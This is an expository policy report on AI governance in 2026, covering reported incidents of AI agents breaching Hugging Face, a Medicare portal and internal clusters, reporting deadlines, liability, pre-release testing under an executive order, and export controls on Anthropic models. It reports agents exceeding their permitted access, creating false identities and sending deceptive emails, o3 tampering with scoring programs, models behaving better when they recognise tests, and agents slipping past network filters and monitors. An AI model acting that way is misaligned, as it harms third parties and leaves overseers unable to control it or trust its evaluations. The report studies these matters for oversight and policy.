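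### Other incidents in 2026

Agents from at least three developers went out of bounds during the year.

| Incident | System affected | Known harm | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March | Meta's internal data | Engineers without permission could see sensitive data for almost two hours | Press reports about a week later |
| Anthropic, from April | Three outside organisations | Models entered their systems, and a malicious package ran on 15 computers | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
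| OpenAI, 18 June | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An agent opened non-public files | OpenAI found it in August and told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents took credentials, code and some internal data | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's research cluster | Agents gained administrator control, with no effect on customer data | OpenAI described it in August |

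Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) explains that someone had misconfigured the test environment for Anthropic's models and left it connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. A model instructed to attack the machines it finds may then have no way to tell a real company from a simulated one. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

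The UK's AI Security Institute has recorded similar behaviour. In one set of 122 runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 runs. Agents stayed within bounds in about 92 per cent of runs, but those that took one unsanctioned action usually took more.

Break-ins by AI agents have continued since October. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that got into the company through third-party software. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. These break-ins may be ordinary crime, since an autonomous agent may be doing exactly what a criminal told it to do.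 They count as a loss of control only if the agent's operator did not intend them.

### The defence that it was only a test

OpenAI points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the protections its customers get, such as filters and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. In later tests with ExploitGym, it found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

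That is good evidence that customers' agents are safer, but the number of agents matters too. Suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that break out of a difficult test from one in 50 to one in 5,000. A service that ran a million equally difficult tasks a day would still have 200 breakouts a day. Most customers set far easier tasks, so the real number would be much lower, but the 100-fold reduction does not show how much lower.

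Developers also have good reason to lower safeguards in some tests, because otherwise they could not find out what a model can do. Such tests need stronger containment, just as a laboratory working with live anthrax needs airlocks and sealed cabinets. But OpenAI removed safeguards from a model it had trained to be persistent, gave it hacking tasks that may have been impossible, and relied on a shared server that agents had already taken over once. Although OpenAI was running a test, the Hugging Face servers involved were real.

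Some incidents happened during ordinary work rather than in tests. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent about a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed data as a result. Meta blamed human error, since the agent had only given an answer, and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The year before, Amazon's in-house coding agent caused at least two outages at the company's cloud business by making faulty changes itself.

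Better monitoring would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI had software that scanned this text for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well they would have worked, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

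The new measures did not contain every agent. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, paused other work and reported the incident by 25 September. This time the company reacted within days instead of weeks.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

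American proposals commonly set a deadline of either 15 days, as in California's frontier safety law and the AI Kill Switch Act, or 72 hours, as in New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027. The effect of either deadline would depend on when the period began.

| Deadline | Notice due, counting from the access on 18 June | Notice due, counting from discovery in August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 21 June | Between 4 August and 3 September |
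| 15 days | 3 July | Between 16 August and 15 September |

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally run from its discovery. On that basis, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August. Earlier notice would have let the government close the hole sooner and check whether anyone else had used it.

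At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. A duty to monitor agents and review their records promptly could have shortened that delay, but a reporting deadline would not have.

The law also has to cover the incident. California treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which the Medicare case did not. State laws also send the report to state officials, who have no obvious reason to pass it to Canberra. European data protection law has its own 72-hour deadline, but it covers personal data and makes the organisation responsible for that data report the breach, so the duty falls on the victim. When Spain's regulator announced its first breach blamed on an autonomous agent, in September, it was relying on information from the company whose systems the agent had entered. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to warn a foreign government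 that its agent has opened the government's files.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection, well within both the 72-hour and 15-day limits. A deadline would have mattered earlier, and only if the law covered escapes inside a developer's own network. If the deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it and asked why the test was still running.

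### Who answers for an agent

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to cause damage, but a court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Schneier on Security compares the Hugging Face breach to Morris's case, describing both as experiments that escaped, and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI.

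The cases differ in intent, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff told their models to attack test targets. On appeal, the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to harm them. Parts of the Act punish reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's staff knew their agents were entering outside systems and let them continue.

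During the attack, one agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written this, a prosecutor could have used it against OpenAI, because the law often attributes what employees do and know at work to the company. The law does not do this for software, because a legal agent must be a person or organisation acting for someone else.

Hugging Face could claim negligence without proving intent, but it would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused a loss as a result. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. OpenAI already owned monitoring software that would have cost it little to run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed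 several warning signs. OpenAI's own publications would be the best evidence that it was careless.

The loss would be harder to establish. Many American courts do not allow a negligence claim for purely financial losses when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time, outside experts and rebuilt servers. It might do better to sue for breach of contract, because OpenAI was a customer and had presumably accepted its terms of use. It may not want to sue at all, since its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

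Responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to a customer, because the customer chooses the task and the permissions while the developer builds the model and its safeguards. Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of the Spanish regulator, warned that an attacker's use of a particular model does not mean its provider's systems were compromised or that the tool was designed for malicious activity. A legislature could impose strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness, as owners of wild animals often must. This would be simple to apply to a developer's own tests, since only the developer could have prevented the agent's escape. For customers' agents, a court would still have to divide liability between the developer and the customer.

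### The official investigations

Official investigators have so far added little to what the companies disclosed. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have been the original reason for it. The commission's consumer-protection powers also do not obviously cover a break-in at another company's servers.

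Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. He has little time left, because his party loses control of Senate committees, and the power to demand documents, in January 2027. Neither inquiry is known to have produced public findings. In Australia, the central facts, including the date of access and the absence of patient records, were known before the parliamentary hearing. The hearing let legislators question the delay in public, but some governments whose systems an agent enters will be unable to get a foreign company to attend.

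METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent investigators examine what drove the agents' behaviour in the most serious ones and how training produced it, according to The Decoder. METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major developers. The July investigation shows why access should not depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and the later takeover of its own cluster from the investigators' remit, although those events would be the best evidence of whether the problem extended beyond one test.

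Aviation offers a model for investigating incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Injured passengers cannot use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so an airline risks less by being frank. OpenAI had no such protection when it published a detailed account of its own mistakes, but a developer that expects to be sued may publish much less.

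## Whether a government can judge a model before its release

Aviation officials review an airliner's design before it carries passengers and can refuse to certify it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government early access to the strongest AI models but no power to refuse one. The value of that access depends on whether officials can predict, within a few weeks, how a model will behave once millions of people use it.

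### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The third section of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains the rules on frontier models. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write a secret test and design a voluntary framework around it.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting others |
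| Approach | A developer asks whether a model it is still building meets the threshold | The developer |
| Designation | A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting others |
| Access | The government gets the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners" | The developer, which may decline |
| Partners | Selected organisations get the model early | The developer and the government together |
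| Release | The developer sells the model | The developer |

The 30 days come before a restricted release, so a bank on the list of trusted partners has to wait too. The order does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming.

Under the order's last clause on frontier models, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, so it does not stop officials from blocking a model under another law.

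The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, because they already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money. It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a rural water company, for example, could see whether it qualifies.

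### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump abandoned in May was much stricter. It proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, and the weaker version followed weeks of conflict inside the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Tom's Hardware also reports the cut from 90 days to 30. The reasons for the change are less certain. Tech Jacks Solutions, which relies on other outlets' reporting, says that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied Trump against the draft. The White House has not confirmed either claim.

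The length of a review matters to developers because they do not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a leading model held first place for a median of about seven weeks. If a 30-day review delayed a model's release but not the release of the rival that would overtake it, the model would lose about 61 per cent of that time.

| Invented case | Day the model goes on sale | Days in first place |
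|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 49 |
| 30-day review | 30 | 19 |
| 30-day review that starts 20 days before the model is ready for sale | 10 | 39 |
| 30-day review, then 30 days with trusted partners only | 60 | 0 |
| 90-day review, as in the May draft | 90 | 0 |
| 30-day review that delays the rival equally | 30 | 49 |

A review is much less of a burden to a developer if it overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway. The developer also keeps its lead if every rival faces the same delay. Under a voluntary scheme, though, a company that submits its model can lose weeks to one that does not. A model that loses first place still keeps selling, since customers who have built software around it rarely switch at once.

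If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, officials have about seven leading models to review each year. Those alone would require about 220 days of reviewing.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline, Semafor reported, and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the text, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same in mid-October.

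The best account is Axios's *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review the models and want versions as close to release as possible. Each model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

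Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the last rule to mean that a developer's own staff may have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. If so, researchers at a developer that takes part would lose their best tool for up to a month, and the developer would have a reason to submit the model as late as it could.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after their release. Officials could not expect DeepSeek to volunteer a model, and they can download it once it is out. But nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be worth more for an American open-weight model than for a closed one. Some smaller developers told Nolan they dislike the exemption because customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

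OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, and Nolan reports that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. Their agreement does not show which of them have since submitted a model. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participants, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

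Since October the administration has asked more of developers, but mostly outside the framework. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover significant actions an agent takes without instruction and in breach of its operator's limits. The next day Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, discussed such incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports.

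On 3 December the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps may improve what companies do before a release, but they do not give officials more time with a model or any power to hold it back. In late November Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described testing under the order as voluntary and run by the NSA.

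### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

Critics with very different politics call the arrangement a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the case in detail. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit and that the company had told officials who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

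*What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, before OpenAI got its go-ahead. The think tank that published it, the Foundation for American Innovation, generally favours the technology industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also sees a licensing system, and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

A licensing system bans acting without permission and lets an official refuse it. The order does neither. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped it. This is a good reason not to fear a formal licensing scheme. But a company that agrees to an official's request has no order to challenge in court, and it may agree because it has seen what export controls did to a competitor.

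The evidence for the charge comes from about four weeks in June and July 2026, before the framework existed. OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch. Outsiders can't tell how officials have behaved since then, because officials publish neither their requests nor the companies' answers.

The clearest test would be whether a developer could decline a review and release its model without being punished. The closest known case supports the critics, since Emil Michael says the export controls came soon after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model. That model was already on sale, so officials might respond differently to a developer that refused to submit a new one, but refusing would be a large risk for the developer.

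The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to set out that power in law, with disclosure and judicial review. A company facing an informal request has neither protection, so in that respect it would be better off under an open licence.

### CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute

The order gives the main role to security agencies, although the United States already had a civilian testing body in CAISI, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its parent, NIST, access to major new models before and after their release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access,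 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Under the order, NIST is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult.

CAISI has been struggling. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year. If each specialist cost $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on models. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could bring the centre more money and attention, or make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses an ally of the president. The administration has renamed the centre the Center for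 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

One public piece of CAISI's recent work is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October. The questions concern procedures that could produce either a useful substance or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

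The exercise provides useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift, because it included no comparison with other tools. Scale's independence is also open to question, because Meta, which builds frontier models, owns almost half of the company.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI, with more than 100 technical staff and about eight times the budget. It also depends on voluntary access and cannot block a release. Developers still give it versions of their models that ordinary customers never see, including some with the cyber filters switched off, as in its network tests.

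The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted in its July 2026 tests show why such access is both valuable and risky. AISI had given Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key safeguards. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, all of which targeted real people and organisations. Nolan reports that the models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring. A customer's model would have had more safeguards, so the count does not predict behaviour in ordinary use. But AISI found a tendency that a test without internet access could have missed, though its tests also imposed on people who had not agreed to take part.

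Britain's access to unreleased models depends on American companies and, increasingly, on American officials. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) could not establish whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework. AISI has tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the framework has not ended British access, though the institute may have received the model before August.

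### Tests that models outgrow

A test measures progress only while some of its tasks are still hard. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few tasks that long. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

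Testers can reach different answers from the same results, depending on what they count as a success. Cheating makes this hard to decide. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a group of research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored its work. The results below, which are invented and are not GPT-5.6 Sol's, show how much the answer can depend on how testers count such attempts.

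| Time the task takes a person | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 hours | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If testers count cheating as failure, the model's success rate falls to half on tasks of about 10 hours. If they leave out the attempts that involved cheating, it falls to half at 16 hours. If they count cheating as success, the model still succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the longest tasks, so the halfway point is above 32 hours. A government with a threshold of 12 hours would have to choose a scoring rule before it could say whether the model was covered. For a cyber test, it may be right to count some cheating as success, because an attacker can use a successful break-in whether or not the model achieved it in the intended way.

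Officials could write longer tasks, but these are slow to prepare. To confirm that a task takes a person about a month, testers have to pay someone, and preferably several people, to complete it.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what the systems can do. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for standard public tests that people can interpret. Max Fenkell of Scale argues for keeping questions secret because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Both concerns are reasonable. An agency could publish its methods, scoring rules and error rates while keeping the questions secret. Because the NSA's benchmark is classified, outsiders can't judge its scoring rules.

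Grading an agent is also different because reviewers have to read the whole record of what it did, and a single run can involve thousands of steps. Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### Models that recognise a test

A good score can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of automated audits. Researchers then suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model behaved somewhat worse. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

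Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of their runs, and they cannot correct that figure unless they know how often the model recognises tests. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which would be a particular problem for a threshold based on cyber skill.

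Testers can respond by copying tasks from real use, reading the model's written reasoning, or examining the activity inside it, as Anthropic did. The last two require access that a developer might not give, and the order does not specify what "access" includes. An official who can only type questions and read answers will learn less than one who can see the model's reasoning and change its safeguards.

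### What fits into 30 days

Computers can run cyber tests continuously, so 30 days is enough for thousands of attempts to break into simulated networks. That is far too short for a good laboratory trial in biology. The largest trial with novices took about eight months from its first session to its results. Officials who wanted such evidence before a release would have to rely on a trial of an earlier model and judge how much the new one had improved.

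Another reason safeguards are hard to test in a month is that a few dozen reviewers have to look for weaknesses that a very large number of users will later search for with no deadline. Fable 5, for example, was already public when the Commerce Department learned that people could get around its safeguards. A review can rule out safeguards that fail easily, but officials need to keep testing after the release and have a quick way to get faults fixed.

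Reviewers could learn more in the same 30 days if they had already worked on earlier versions of the model. The administration prefers to review models close to release, which makes sense for safeguards because developers often finish those last. But an earlier look at capabilities would give officials time to design tests for whatever surprised them.

### What the order does not cover

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that staff at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the products' safeguards. This shows a weakness in the safeguards more than it measures the danger, because a plan that looks viable on paper may still fail. A model with this weakness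 could still fall below the order's cyber threshold.

If hacking ability determines which models are reviewed, the review may still catch most of the chemical and biological risk from the largest general-purpose models. A model good enough at hacking to be covered is probably also strong in chemistry and biology, and officials could examine those abilities in the same review. The trigger is more likely to miss a model specialised in biology, or a cheaper general-purpose model with poor filters.

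Internal use is a larger gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, from a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to developers' own staff were about two months ahead of the public ones. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. A developer may ask officials about a model still under development, but the 30 days of access depend on a planned release. If a company finishes a model 60 days before release and submits it 30 days before, its staff have already used it for a month. If the company never plans to release the model, the order sets no time for officials to receive it.

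A model can cause damage before its release. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic also found this year's cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In the statement published by OpenAI, the companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The order did not require this, and a less responsible company could have kept the discovery to itself.

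The America First Policy Institute proposes that developers give officials any model as soon as it matches or exceeds the developer's best. It would also consider monthly reports on such models, which would be less work for both sides. A small agency would struggle to use frequent access, because developers produce many intermediate versions and never sell most of them. Reports could help officials choose which versions to examine, if somebody checked the figures.

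### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can see a model months before any official does. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators could follow a model through training, watch how staff use it, and ask engineers what caused a strange result. An external auditor of the kind the Accord requires may visit only from time to time.

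How much the public learns from an outside evaluation depends on the terms agreed between the evaluator and the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Anthropic gave METR more freedom to review its 2025 assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR could read passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and it published its own review, including its disagreements with the assessment. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation fell between these two, since the investigators published critical findings but OpenAI could remove non-public information.

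There are legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since a report that described an unfixed flaw or a training method could help thieves and competitors. But an evaluator can state whether the company's precautions are adequate, and whether the company refused a request for access, without publishing such details. If the company may also edit those two statements, readers cannot tell whether a good result has been censored.

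The Associated Press points out that developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or dismiss them. An evaluator who depends on the company for future work may soften a criticism without being asked. Amodei's plan for federal legislation would make embedded evaluators mandatory, which would at least stop a company from dismissing all of them.

Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what role is left for government testers if companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. Officials know which foreign groups are trying to break into which networks, and can test a model against classified systems that no company may see. But they have far less time with a model than an evaluator embedded with its developers. Government testers and embedded evaluators would complement each other if the latter could take a concern to CAISI or the NSA without asking the company's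 permission.

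## Whether restricting access works across borders

If US officials decide that an American model is dangerous, they can press its developer to hold it back, but they have no such power over a Chinese company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later. Restricting access abroad therefore at best delays other countries from getting the capability, and it can deny the model to allies as well as adversaries.

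### Use, weights and chips

A government can restrict the use of a model that runs on its developer's servers, the possession of the model's weights, or the chips that developers need to train and run it.

| What the government restricts | Who enforces it | How people get round it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | The developer, which checks accounts, locations and payments | False identities, front companies, resellers | Within hours |
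| Possession of weights | The developer's security staff, backed by laws on theft and exports | Hacking, bribing employees | At once, but a single leak ends it for good |
| Chips | The Commerce Department, customs officers, chip makers and allied governments | Smuggling through third countries, renting foreign data centres, making chips at home | Over months or years, mostly on future models |

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs advanced chips to run the model for many users. A laboratory with plenty of chips has less need to steal, because it can train its own model and save time by training on a hosted model's answers.

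Restrictions on use are cheap for the government because the developer enforces them, but finding smuggled chips takes investigators. The Commerce Department's export bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on public sale with filters meant to block hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company who said officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

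Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced that it was shutting off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

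Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood from officials that Amazon's bypass was the problem. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. These reasons call for different remedies. Keeping the model from particular users would address the concern about foreign intelligence, a better filter would address the bypass, and a head start for the government's defenders would address the concern about its own systems.

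On 12 June, Anthropic said the bypass technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that all eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. Officials could answer that a small gap in the filters might lead to a larger one, and that the capabilities behind Fable 5's filters were much greater than those behind Kimi's.

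The two sides also disagree about who refused to cooperate. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico, which quoted another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so no developer could release a model if one bypass justified a recall.

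Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter. Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the department's experts were less alarmed than its secretary, but CAISI has not published its findings.

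### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used this power. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Just Security notes that the department fairly regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

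Export controls are hard to apply to remote use of a model because nothing obviously leaves the country. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer travels. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that power yet.

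The government's best argument is that a foreigner with enough of a model's answers can copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving the same person the machine-readable version does not, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Copying a model through its answers looks similar. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal authority plausible. He has also suggested that some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

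Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had judged all the models by one standard. The signatories included Jay Obernolte, sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Legion, the legal technology company with Canadian staff, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

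### The terms of restoration

Service returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Allied defenders waited longest, because Anthropic was still negotiating at that point to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

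According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government research.

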